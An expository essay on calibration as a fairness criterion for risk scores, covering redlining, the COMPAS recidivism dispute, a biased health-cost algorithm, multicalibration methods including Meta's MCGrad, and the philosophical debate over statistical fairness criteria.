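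The bank loses money by turning away good borrowers, which is what Gary Becker meant by a taste for discrimination. Becker's definition also covered employers who reject people out of ignorance of their abilities, and Corbett-Davies and Goel stress that redlining, too, can result from inexperience. A designer who leaves out useful variables by mistake does the same damage as one who leaves them out on purpose. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training tends to produce calibrated scores, but this does not prevent redlining. They compare a score with the best one obtainable from the same data, and the bank's estimates are already the best obtainable from districts alone.

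Coarse scores can also shield a group from detention. If white defendants' average risk is below the detention threshold, a court could give every white defendant the average score and detain none, while still detaining high-risk black defendants.

Corbett-Davies and Goel tested the effect of coarsening on the Broward data. They estimated each defendant's risk of a violent arrest and assumed that a court would detain anyone above 25%. They then merged more and more low-risk and high-risk black defendants, giving everyone in the merged group its average risk. Only 21% of black defendants had a violent arrest, so the merging moved people below the threshold and reduced the false positive rate. The rate matched that of white defendants once the AUC for black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Merging preserves calibration, so a county that checked only calibration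 and false positive rates could have approved a score that barely distinguished higher-risk black defendants from lower-risk ones.

Equal calibration alone even permits a score equal to one minus a person's true risk, which gives 0.1 to people with a 90% risk and 0.9 to people with a 10% risk. Only the stricter condition, calibration within groups, rules out such a score.

Broad categories such as "low", "medium" and "high" can also mislead. A designer can set different cutoffs for two groups so that each category has the same average risk in both. The categories will look calibrated, but a court that detains everyone in the high category will detain some members of one group and release equally risky members of the other.

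If the cutoffs are the same for everyone, the categories will usually be slightly miscalibrated, for the same reason that a common threshold gives unequal PPVs. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that this error can't exceed one category, because everyone in a higher category is riskier than everyone in a lower one. They estimate that the COMPAS gap between women and men was about two categories, so sorting risks into ten categories can't explain it.

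Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using sex or race where it improves the estimate, and then applying the same threshold to everyone. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) revised and greatly extended the paper, and put more weight on judging algorithms by their consequences. They simulate a college with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. They test a form of predictive parity that requires the same share of rejected applicants of each race to be people who would have graduated if admitted. For every policy that met this condition, another policy would have admitted a class that was both better prepared and more diverse. They prove that some other fairness criteria almost always have this defect, but the proof does not extend to predictive parity, so the simulated result may depend on the details of the simulation.

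### When arrest stands in for offending

A bank that uses all its data at least predicts the event it cares about, since a missed payment is a missed payment. Courts care about crime but observe only arrests and convictions. If nobody is arrested without having committed an offence, then at any given score

arrest rate = offence rate × chance that an offender is arrested.

Suppose offenders in a heavily policed group have a 50% chance of arrest, and offenders in a less policed group have a 30% chance. A calibrated arrest score of 0.15 then corresponds to an offence risk of 0.15 / 0.5 = 30% in the first group and 0.15 / 0.3 = 50% in the second. To detain people with an offence risk of at least 40%, a court would need a score threshold of 0.20 for the first group and 0.12 for the second. If it used 0.15 for both, it would detain people in the first group with an offence risk as low as 30% and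 release people in the second with risks of up to 50%.

The problem doesn't show up in the arrest data, because the score predicts arrests correctly in both groups. Switching to ProPublica's standard wouldn't help, since a false positive rate based on arrests counts flagged people who reoffended but were never caught as wrongly flagged.

A modest difference in policing could change the interpretation of the COMPAS results. In the low-risk category, the arrest rate was about 1.2 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. This suggests the score was lenient toward black defendants if offenders of both races were equally likely to be arrested. If black offenders were 1.2 times as likely as white offenders to be arrested, the two groups would have offended at the same rate. At a higher ratio, the score would have been too harsh on black defendants in this category.

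The evidence on whether police arrest black offenders more readily than white offenders varies by type of offence. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite a 2006 study by Ramchand and colleagues, which found that members of minorities who commit drug crimes are substantially more likely to be arrested than white people who commit the same crimes. For violence, Skeem and Lowenkamp reported in 2016 that the racial mix of people arrested matches both what victims describe and what people say about their own offending. D'Alessio and Stolzenberg found in 2003 that white offenders were somewhat more likely than black offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault.

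Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore suggest predicting arrests for violence instead of arrests for any crime. This is sensible, but violent arrests are rarer and harder to predict, as the weak COMPAS violence score showed. Racial gaps also remain. In Flores and colleagues' figures, high-risk black defendants had more violent arrests than high-risk white defendants, and the gap was much wider than for arrests of any kind. If arrests for violence are roughly unbiased in Broward, that gap suggests lenient scoring of black defendants. However, the studies of violent arrests were not specific to Broward, so that assumption may not hold there.

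Biased arrest records do less damage as an input to the score than as the outcome it predicts. Suppose a black and a white defendant have sold drugs equally often, but the black defendant has more arrests for it. A model that treats all drug arrests alike will rate the black defendant as riskier. If the outcome is measured correctly, past drug arrests will predict less for black defendants, and a model that includes race can learn to give those arrests less weight. When the outcome is biased, the model has no correct outcomes to learn from. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this "label bias" and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

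### A health score that predicted spending

The harm from choosing the wrong outcome to predict is easiest to document when researchers have a better measure to compare it with. They had such a measure in American health care. Health systems there run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because the programmes are expensive, health systems use commercial risk scores to choose the patients. By industry estimates, scores of this type cover about 200 million people a year.

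Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used scores. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the four researchers, had also helped prove the 2016 theorem on calibration and balance. Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial algorithm's output, but this team also had its inputs and the patients' later records. Their data covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

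The researchers chose equal calibration as their test because it best matched the way the hospital used the score. For an outcome that is a quantity, equal calibration requires the same average in both groups at each risk score R:

E[Y | R, black] = E[Y | R, white].

The score did well on the test for cost of care, since black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs. It failed the test for health. At the 97th percentile of the score, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8.

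The algorithm predicted costs, and the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients because black patients had less access to care. Across the whole sample, black patients had on average 58% more active conditions than white patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). They also had fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. Patients with equal spending could therefore have different needs. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, more of the spending on black patients went on care such as emergency treatment for complications of diabetes or high blood pressure.

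Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many places black patients were losing. They replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A count of chronic conditions can understate illness in patients who see doctors less often, because some of their conditions may be undiagnosed. If black patients had less access to care, the true gap would be larger than the measured one. The researchers checked laboratory results and vital signs, which depend less on a doctor's diagnosis, and found more signs of uncontrolled illness among black patients than among white patients with the same score. The simulation also assumes that places should go to the sickest patients, as do health systems that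 use a risk score to allocate them. However, a programme may help other patients more.

The score was a reasonable forecast of spending, and an insurer could have used it to plan a budget. It became discriminatory when health systems used it to decide who needed care. NIHCM's *Research Insights* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues explored several alternative algorithms and judged each by how much it reduced black patients' excess of chronic conditions at a given score. They kept equal calibration as the standard and changed the outcome. A court can't easily do the same, because it has no record of crimes that police never discovered.

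### Calibration for many overlapping groups

Coarse scores are easier to fix, provided the data contain the information the scores leave out. If a score of 0.3 covers equal numbers of people with risks of 10% and 50%, it is calibrated for the group as a whole but not for either half. Testing calibration within each half as well would reveal the problem.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a requirement called multicalibration. Its example is a lender that studies most of its customers carefully but estimates the same low chance of repaying for every member of a disadvantaged group. Ordinary calibration by group would allow this, even though it harms the group's creditworthy members.

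The definition starts with a collection C of groups, which may overlap and may number in the millions. A score is multicalibrated to within α if, for every group G in C and every score s,

| outcome rate among members of G with score s − s | ≤ α,

apart from at most a share α of each group. The exception is needed because a few scores may be so rare in a group that nobody can estimate their outcome rates.

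The collection can't include every possible group, because one of those groups is everyone who later defaults, and only perfect predictions would pass. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit it to groups that a simple rule can identify from the data, such as all combinations of up to four characteristics. The rules don't have to mention race or sex. For example, a lender's predictions might have to be accurate for self-employed renters under 30.

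The multicalibration paper uses a weather forecast to explain why it strengthens calibration instead of requiring equal error rates. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts are excellent, but they violate balance because the sunny days in A had an 80% chance of rain and the sunny days in B had a 20% chance. City A might lose tourists on its sunny days, but nobody could have known in advance which days those would be, and multicalibration requires accuracy only on groups that someone could have identified beforehand.

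### How the correction works and why it stops

A lender can start with any score and correct it in a loop:

1. Divide the scores into narrow bands.
2. For each group in the collection, and each band with enough of the group's members in it, compare their average score with their outcome rate.
3. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of every member of that group in that band.
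4. Repeat until every comparison is within the tolerance.

For example, 100 applicants from the southern district might all have a score of 0.3. The collection contains two groups: everyone in the district, and the 50 people there with good credit records, whose true risk is 10%. The outcome rate across the whole district is 30%, so the first comparison shows no error. The score is 0.2 too high for people with good records, so the loop lowers their scores to 0.1. Only the other 50 applicants now have a score of 0.3, and their outcome rate is 50%. When the loop checks the whole district again, this error shows up, and the loop raises their scores to 0.5. The bank then has the information to accept the applicants with good records.

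Correcting one group can create errors in another that overlaps it, so it isn't obvious that the loop ever finishes. The proof that it does tracks the total squared distance between people's scores and their true risks. If x is a person's score, p the true risk, and n people have scores that are too low by δ on average, then adding δ to their scores reduces the total by

Σ(p − x)² − Σ(p − x − δ)² = 2δ × nδ − nδ² = nδ².

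In the example, the total starts at 100 × 0.2² = 4. Each of the two corrections reduces it by 50 × 0.2² = 2, so the total ends at zero.

The total can never fall below zero, so the loop can make only a limited number of corrections. If everyone starts with a score of 0.5, the squared distance is at most 0.25 per person. With a tolerance of 0.1 and every comparison covering at least 1% of the population, each correction removes an average of at least 0.1² × 0.01 = 0.0001 per person. The loop therefore stops after at most 2,500 corrections, however many groups the collection contains. Outcome rates estimated from a sample are slightly wrong, which loosens this limit but doesn't change the argument.

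Every correction also makes the score more accurate, so a lender does not have to sacrifice accuracy to achieve multicalibration, as it usually would to equalize error rates. But the model becomes more complicated, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes, because each correction adds another rule to the original score. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) adds that the program has to save its corrections and apply them one at a time to each new person's score, a practical detail missing from the original pseudocode.

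### What it costs in data and computation

For a collection in which every group makes up at least a share γ of the population, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of people with known outcomes needs to grow no faster than

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5).

Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the number of people required, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45, and protecting groups a tenth as large multiplies it by about 32. These are worst-case guarantees, so a particular lender may need far fewer people. Even so, a small minority within a minority is hard to protect, and lenders may have studied such groups least.

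The method is demanding partly because it reuses data. Each correction changes who is in each band, so the loop's later comparisons depend on its earlier results. With repeated use of the same sample, the loop may start to correct accidents of that sample instead of real errors. Collecting a new sample for each correction would be very wasteful. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead put a separate procedure between the loop and the data. It checks the loop's current estimate for a group and band, and returns a slightly noisy outcome rate only if the estimate is clearly wrong. This borrows from differential privacy, a set of methods for limiting what an analysis reveals about any one person. Because the procedure reveals little about any individual in the sample, the corrections carry over to people outside it.

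Computing time is a bigger obstacle for large collections, because the basic loop checks every group and so takes time proportional to the number of groups. If the groups have a convenient structure, a learning algorithm can search for miscalibrated ones without checking them all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no such shortcut works in general.

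### What multicalibration leaves untouched

Multicalibration can separate people only by characteristics in the data. If a lender records only postal districts, no rule can pick out the southern applicants with good credit, and the redlining score will pass. How strict the requirement is also depends on the groups chosen, and a lender that chooses a few large ones will hardly have to change anything.

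Multicalibration does not repair a wrong outcome measure. If an arrest score of 0.15 corresponds to a 30% risk of offending in one group and 50% in another, the loop compares the score with arrests, finds that 15% of each group are arrested, and changes nothing. Applying it to the hospital's score would predict more precisely how little the health system spends on various groups of black patients. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that the most important part of a theory of algorithmic fairness missing from their method is a way to address unfair data. They also accept that a lender may have reason to favour a group whose true ability to repay is lower because of past discrimination, but multicalibration gives no guidance on whether to do so.

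### Use at scale

Few companies adopted multicalibration at first. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Meta, gives three reasons. Engineers had to define every group by hand (for example, adults in the US), the methods were too slow for large datasets, and they could make predictions worse by fitting random noise in the data.

Engineers only have to give MCGrad a list of characteristics, such as age and country. It then trains a set of small decision trees to correct the errors of an existing model. Each tree divides people by yes-or-no questions about these characteristics and the model's own prediction. A tree can therefore isolate, say, people under 25 in one country whose predicted chance is between 0.2 and 0.3, which is a group and a score band in the sense of the original loop. Because the corrections change the predictions, MCGrad repeats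 the process in rounds. It checks each round on held-back data and stops when the predictions no longer improve. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) also uses decision trees, but without score bands.

Tax and colleagues measure the remaining error by sorting a group's members by score and finding the range of scores where predictions and outcomes differ most in total. They divide this total by the number of people in the group to get the size of the error, then divide that by its standard deviation to show how strong the evidence is that the error is real. An error of 0.05 may be 20 standard deviations in a large group and only 2 in a small one, where it could easily be chance. Their multicalibration error is the largest of these standardized values across all groups. It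 reflects the group with the strongest evidence of error, which may not be the group with the largest error, so a large error in a small group can go unnoticed.

On public benchmark datasets, MCGrad improved multicalibration and often accuracy as well. Meta now uses it on hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions a second. In live trials on 27 models, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard method that corrects all scores with a single curve, on 24 of them. In a separate comparison covering more than 120 models, it improved three measures of performance:

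| Measure | Share of models improved |
|---|---|
| Log loss, a penalty for confident mistakes | 88.7% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well the model finds positive cases | 76.7% |
| Expected calibration error across the whole population | 86.0% |

These results support the theoretical claim that correcting subgroups tends to improve a model overall. They are weaker evidence about fairness, because all three measures are averages over everyone, and a model can improve on average without improving for a disadvantaged group. Meta may also have adopted the method for reasons other than fairness. Tax and colleagues note that some engineers want better predictions and have no particular group in mind to protect.

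Tax and colleagues cite work that applies multicalibration, for the same reason, to predictions on unfamiliar data and to the confidence scores of large language models. A confidence score estimates the chance that the model's answer is right. If a model answers equal numbers of geography and medical questions with 80% confidence, and gets 95% of the geography questions and 65% of the medical ones right, its confidence is calibrated overall but dangerously high for medicine. Multicalibration across the two subjects would require higher scores for geography and lower scores for medicine. As with arrests and medical costs, the result depends on the outcome measure. If the people who grade the medical answers often mark wrong ones as right, the corrected scores for medicine will still be too high.

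## The philosophical debate, 2018 to 2026

Few philosophers or legal scholars think calibration is enough to make a score fair, since a redlining bank's scores can be calibrated, and so can scores that predict the wrong outcome. Scholars disagree about whether a fair score must be calibrated. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, reports that researchers have found few statistical criteria that might be necessary for fairness and none that is sufficient. Calibration within groups is still the strongest candidate for a necessary criterion. Predictive parity is a weaker candidate, largely because of an example about coins.

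### Scores as evidence

The usual argument for calibration is about what an official should conclude from a score. In *Fairness in machine learning: Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness* (2020), the philosopher Robert Long imagines that a score of 8 goes with an 80% chance of a new arrest for white defendants and a 60% chance for black defendants. A judge who doesn't know this and detains everyone who scores 8 or more will needlessly detain 20% of the white defendants with a score of 8 and 40% of the black ones. Long points out that an accurate score with a lower detention threshold for black defendants would have the same effect. A judge who knows about the gap has a reason to read the same score differently for each race.

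For Long, a fair decision is mainly a matter of setting the right threshold, which depends on how good or bad each possible result is. Let v(TP) be the value of detaining someone who would have been arrested again, v(FP) the value of detaining someone who would not, and v(FN) and v(TN) the values of releasing them. Detention then has the higher expected value when the chance of arrest is above

[v(TN) − v(FP)] / [v(TN) − v(FP) + v(TP) − v(FN)].

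If correct decisions count as 0, a needless detention as −3 and a missed arrest as −1, the threshold for detention is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%. The formula does not include the group's base rate, so a higher base rate is no reason to change the threshold. Greater harm from detention would be a reason, and Long sees many reasons to think that pretrial detention is worse for black defendants and their communities. A court that accepts this should raise the threshold for them openly, since a miscalibrated score would produce the right threshold only by luck.

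This argument supports calibration more than it supports predictive parity, since the PPV also depends on how far above the threshold people are.

### Are unequal false positive rates unfair?

Long also argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. In one example, a teacher grades two sections of 30 students and gives every paper an A or a B. A B is correct 80% of the time in both sections.

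| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

In Long's example, Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that students who deserved an A were four times as likely to be undergraded in his section as in section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because a B there would have been just as likely to be a mistake. Long argues that if nobody in a group has a reason to prefer being in the other group, nobody has a valid complaint about how the procedure treats their group, so the procedure isn't unfair to it.

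In Long's grading example, only 60% of the As in section 2 (six of ten) go to papers that deserve them, compared with 90% in section 1. The grades have predictive parity but they aren't calibrated. Whether Filbert should prefer section 1 depends on how the mistakes come about. If the teacher grades without regard to section, his paper would have received a B in either one, and the gap arises only because more of the A papers in section 2 are hard to recognize. But if the teacher marks section 2 more harshly because its students usually do worse, Filbert has a good reason to prefer section 1. The argument shows that unequal false positive rates can arise without unfair treatment, though Long accepts that they can still be evidence of it.

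A second argument avoids this problem. When base rates differ and the score is calibrated, a court can generally equalize false positive rates only by using different thresholds for each group. If a county used COMPAS to give cash payments to people at high risk of arrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for black defendants, so some of them would get nothing while white defendants with the same risk were paid. Fairness doesn't seem to require this. Long suggests that equal false positive rates appeal to people in the COMPAS case because they happen to help the disadvantaged group there.

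Someone who would not have reoffended may still object to being flagged, however reliable the label is for the judge. The principle that like cases should be treated alike does not settle the dispute because, according to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on algorithmic fairness, both sides can appeal to it. Defenders of predictive parity compare people with the same score, while defenders of equal error rates compare people who behave in the same way.

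Long thinks the objection seems persuasive because of cases in which the facts are known. Suppose 150 people are known to be short enough for a caving trip that has room for 120. A fair lottery gives each of them a 20% chance of being left out, and a lottery that left out men more often would be unjust. A judge can't hold such a lottery among people who will not reoffend, because nobody knows who they are. The judge can only treat people alike if the evidence about them is alike.

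This is a good defence of the judge but not of a county choosing a tool, because the county can see from past cases whom the mistakes will affect. Long allows who is affected to count indirectly. If many needless detentions in one community do more damage than the same number spread widely, the extra harm justifies a higher threshold for detention in that community.

The objection is also stronger when the fact already exists, as with a disease or a deserved grade. A positive test result for a healthy person is wrong when it is given, whereas a forecast that someone has a 70% chance of arrest may be accurate even if that person is never arrested.

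### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, uses a single example to argue against nearly all the statistical criteria. Each person receives a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The people are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. To predict whose coins will land heads, a predictor uses the number on each coin's label as that person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

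The predictor does not use room membership, and no other predictor could be expected to do as well. Hedden considers it perfectly fair, and in particular thinks it treats no one unfairly because of their room.

Room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels, 9 + 1 = 10 people in room A get heads, and so do 6 + 4 = 10 people in room B. Each room has 20 people, so both base rates are 50%. The two rooms nevertheless differ on ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers:

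| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| NPV | 88% | 60% |
| FPR divided by FNR | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

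The scores satisfy only calibration within groups. In room A, nine of the 12 people with a score of 0.75 get heads, as does one of the eight with 0.125. In room B, six of the ten people with a score of 0.6 get heads, as do four of the ten with 0.4. The impossibility theorems do not apply, because the base rates are equal. The rooms differ on the other criteria because the coins in room A are easier to predict than those in room B.

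The coin predictor violates equal PPV, among other criteria. This matters for the COMPAS dispute because Northpointe had based its defense on the predictive values of a label. If the coin predictor is fair, a gap in those values does not prove that a score is unfair, and neither does a gap in false positive rates.

Hedden admits that rooms are unlike races. Nobody has suffered oppression for being in room A, and the room has no effect on the coin. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness. Hedden also gives a version without coins, in which the people scored by any perfectly calibrated predictor of recidivism are randomly assigned to two rooms. Depending on who ends up in which room, the predictor may violate the same ten criteria, yet it treats no one unfairly because of their room.

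The example does not prove that fairness requires calibration, since calibration has survived only one case. To show that it is required, Hedden relies on the argument about evidence. If the same score corresponds to different probabilities in two groups, using it seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. Hedden adds in a footnote that this argument may support only equal calibration between groups, and that whether the score matches the actual rate may be a matter of accuracy.

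In another footnote, Hedden describes a harder case. The coins have no labels, but everyone in room A is known to have a coin with a 0.1 chance of heads, and everyone in room B a coin with a 0.3 chance. If the rooms are equally large, a predictor that ignores them can do no better than give everyone 0.2, which is twice the true chance in room A. A predictor can be calibrated within each room only if it uses room membership. If fairness requires both calibration and ignoring group membership, no predictor here is fair. Hedden would rather drop the requirement to ignore group membership, but people who think a fair score must be blind to race will drop the calibration requirement instead.

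### Belief and action

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive parity addresses the wrong question, because it concerns what an official should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what the official does. A doctor may recommend rabies treatment for a baby found in a house with a bat, even though the baby almost certainly doesn't have rabies, because the disease is fatal if untreated. A juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should acquit John of a crime but hold him liable in a civil suit. In both examples, the right action depends on how harmful a mistake would be as well as on what the doctor or juror believes.

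Hellman also describes an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Whether this is unfair to men depends on whether the errors raise or lower their grades.

These examples show that equal predictive values are not enough for fair treatment, but not that predictive values are irrelevant to it. Hellman says that a decision rule can take the form "act when you are this confident", and that applying different rules of this form to black and white people would clearly be disparate treatment. A court can't follow one such rule for everyone if its score is miscalibrated. If a court uses the scores in Long's example and means to detain people with at least a 70% chance of arrest, it will detain black defendants whom its own rule would release. The exam example is also a stronger objection to comparing overall accuracy than to calibration, because a test of calibration shows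 whether a score is too high or too low.

Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups, instead of predictive parity. The ratio is meant to show how a tool weighs the two kinds of error. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a terrorist, while criminal courts let many guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one. In the Broward data, the ratio is about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as if missing a reoffender were the worse error for black defendants and wrongly flagging a non-reoffender were the worse error for white defendants.

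Hellman concedes that this impression can mislead. The error rates cover everyone, including people for whom the evidence is clear, so the ratio can differ even when a tool weighs the errors identically. The coin predictor applies the same threshold in both rooms, yet its ratios are 3 and 1. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to investigate the data and the society that produced them, not as unfair in themselves. Hedden can accept this because he allows that violations of the other criteria may be evidence of unfairness.

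Hellman also defends using race inside an algorithm. Unstable housing, for example, might predict recidivism for white defendants but not for black ones, and a model that includes race as an input can use housing data only for the group where it is predictive. Many designers assume that American law forbids this. Hellman argues that the constitutional rules are less strict, because some uses of racial classifications do not count as disparate treatment. If she is right, the law permits more calibration of scores by race than these designers think.

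### Accurate predictions in an unjust society

Sandra Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) argues, in Hellman's summary, that any method of predicting crime from existing data will produce racially unequal results because of past and present racial inequalities in crime and arrests. The results would be unequal even if the data had no errors. Suppose black children go to worse schools and leave earlier, and leaving school early predicts recidivism. A score that uses education will then be higher on average for black defendants, and a court that relies on it will detain more of them. Hellman calls this compounding a prior injustice.

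If injustice has raised a group's rate of arrest, a calibrated score must also be higher on average for that group, so a calibration test can't detect the injustice. Anyone who thinks a court should not add to such an injustice therefore has a reason to deny that calibration is sufficient for fairness.

Hedden would reply that the unfairness lies in society or in the court's decisions, not in the predictor. The remedy might then be reparations, criminal justice reform or a different threshold for each group. This is a reasonable use of the word "unfair", but a county must still decide whether to use the score before any of those reforms happen. Mayson's argument does not particularly support ProPublica's standard either, because a score with equal error rates would also rely on what happened in the past, as does a judge who predicts crime by intuition.

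### Are people like coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue in *People are not coins* that a conclusion about coins does not carry over to tools such as COMPAS. One can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but nobody can release the same defendant repeatedly to see how often an arrest follows. A risk score therefore has to rely on what similar people did.

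Viganò and colleagues see this as a moral difference as well as a practical one. A car insurer might set a driver's premium from that driver's own record, or from the accidents of other people of the same age. Under the second method, a careful driver pays for other people's accidents. Viganò and colleagues connect the objection to the second method with a duty to treat people as individuals, which several philosophers have defended. Stronger reasons can override this duty, for instance when statistics about a patient's group help a doctor save the patient's life.

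They compare Hedden's argument to finding that some healthy whales are red. This would show that whales in general don't need to be blue to be healthy, but one species still might. Similarly, equal error rates might be necessary for fair predictions based on other people's data, even if they are unnecessary in his coin example. Such predictions are already open to objection, and perhaps a court can justify them only if it spreads the harm of its mistakes proportionately across groups.

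The logic is sound. Viganò and colleagues deliberately claim only that Hedden has not ruled the criteria out for tools like COMPAS, not that any particular criterion is required. But the reply has trouble with the version without coins. A recidivism predictor would have learned from other people's records, and it can still violate the criteria between randomly chosen rooms without being unfair to anyone because of their room. To resist this, one would have to say that the criteria apply only to certain groups, such as races. That view is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the difference between people and coins. Equalizing error rates by race also does nothing to make a prediction more individual.

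### Tracking the base rate

Benjamin Eva rejects the premise that the same score must correspond to the same probability in every group. In an example that Hu discusses, an insurer scores drivers by their credit rating. Among drivers with a risk score of 5%, the true risk is 3.75% for young drivers and 2.5% for old ones, so old drivers get a worse deal. Among drivers with a score of 10%, old drivers get a better deal, which cancels out their disadvantage at 5%. Eva concludes that the insurer does not systematically favour either age group, and that calibration is therefore unnecessary.

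Hu objects that this does little for an old driver with good credit, who pays too much regardless of what old drivers with bad credit pay. The example works only if fairness is owed to an age group as a whole. But Hedden is concerned with unfairness to individuals because of their group, and in that sense of unfairness, one person's gain does not make up for another's loss.

In place of calibration, Eva proposed in 2022 that scores should satisfy base rate tracking. The difference between two groups' average scores should equal the difference between their base rates:

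average S in group a − average S in group b = base rate of a − base rate of b.

The coin predictor satisfies base rate tracking, since the average score and the base rate are 0.5 in both rooms. But so does a predictor that gives everyone one minus the number on their coin, which reverses everyone's odds. Base rate tracking is therefore a weak safeguard on its own. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, which takes up the proposal, Eva claims only that it is at least necessary.

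The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* questions whether fairness requires base rate tracking, since airports screen everyone's bags although some passengers pose a greater risk, and people regard this as fair. However, screening is a decision, while base rate tracking applies to scores. An airport could have accurate estimates of risk and still choose to treat everyone alike.

Base rate tracking also fails to avoid the conflict with equal error rates. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that it is strictly weaker than calibration and yet still incompatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. A short calculation shows why. If equalized odds holds, people without the outcome have the same average score x in both groups, and people with it have the same average y. A group with base rate p then has an average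 score of

(1 − p)x + py = x + p(y − x).

The two groups' average scores differ by (y − x) times the difference in their base rates. Base rate tracking requires the difference in average scores to equal the difference in base rates, so if the base rates differ, y − x must be 1. For scores between 0 and 1, this is possible only if prediction is perfect.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration in another way. They show that their condition, Spanning, follows from calibration but can hold together with equalized odds in non-trivial cases. This makes a compromise possible, but whether it's attractive depends on how much of the argument about evidence still applies to the weaker condition.

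*Reevaluating COMPAS* presents four ways of applying Eva's proposal to the Broward scores, and the choice between them can reverse the result. If the higher-risk label counts as a score of 100% and the lower-risk label as 0%, the average score is 59% for black defendants and 35% for white defendants. That 24-point gap is twice the 12-point gap in base rates, so COMPAS seems to exaggerate the difference between the races. If the labels instead count as 62% and 32%, the arrest rates of everyone who received them, the averages are about 50% and 42%. The gap is then only 7 points before rounding, and COMPAS seems to understate the difference.

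### Criteria for disadvantaged groups

Other philosophers think a group's history matters. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argued in 2023 that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its designer could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for the advantaged group. In their view, people who endorse such a model reinforce past injustice, especially when that injustice caused the gap in accuracy.

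Lazar and Stone can agree with Hedden about the coins. The predictor is right about 80% of the people in room A and 60% in room B, but nobody could improve it, and room B isn't a disadvantaged group. They deny that a criterion has to apply to every pair of groups or to none. Their condition can also detect redlining, which calibration does not. The argument is persuasive in showing that calibration isn't sufficient for fairness, but it gives no reason to tolerate miscalibration and doesn't settle how large a loss to the advantaged group would be unreasonable.

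Babic and Johnson King, in work from 2025 that the *Stanford Encyclopedia* also describes, hold that fairness requires equal care for each group. Like Hellman, they look at the balance between false positives and false negatives, and they treat a difference between groups as evidence of unfairness that other facts may outweigh. The coin predictor makes three false positives and one false negative in room A, and four of each in room B. This difference needs an explanation, and the labels on the coins fully explain it. The example therefore doesn't refute their view, but mostly because the view is weaker than a strict requirement would be.

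David Gray Grant makes the stronger claim that fairness requires equalized odds. Hu lists Grant's 2023 article among attempts to rehabilitate criteria that other philosophers had dismissed. Grant defends a revised version of the criterion, so the coin predictor's violation of the usual version does not refute the claim. But if the predictor also violates the revised version, Grant needs a reason to call it unfair. Defending equalized odds also doesn't by itself show that calibration is unnecessary. If fairness requires both, no imperfect score can be fair to groups with different base rates.

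Fabian Beigang and Sune Holm, also in 2023, tried to reconcile criteria that seem to conflict, which challenges the assumption that one has to choose between them. Any reconciliation must address the coin example as well as the impossibility theorems. Equal base rates would remove the conflict between the criteria, but the two rooms already have equal base rates, and their PPVs and error rates still differ.

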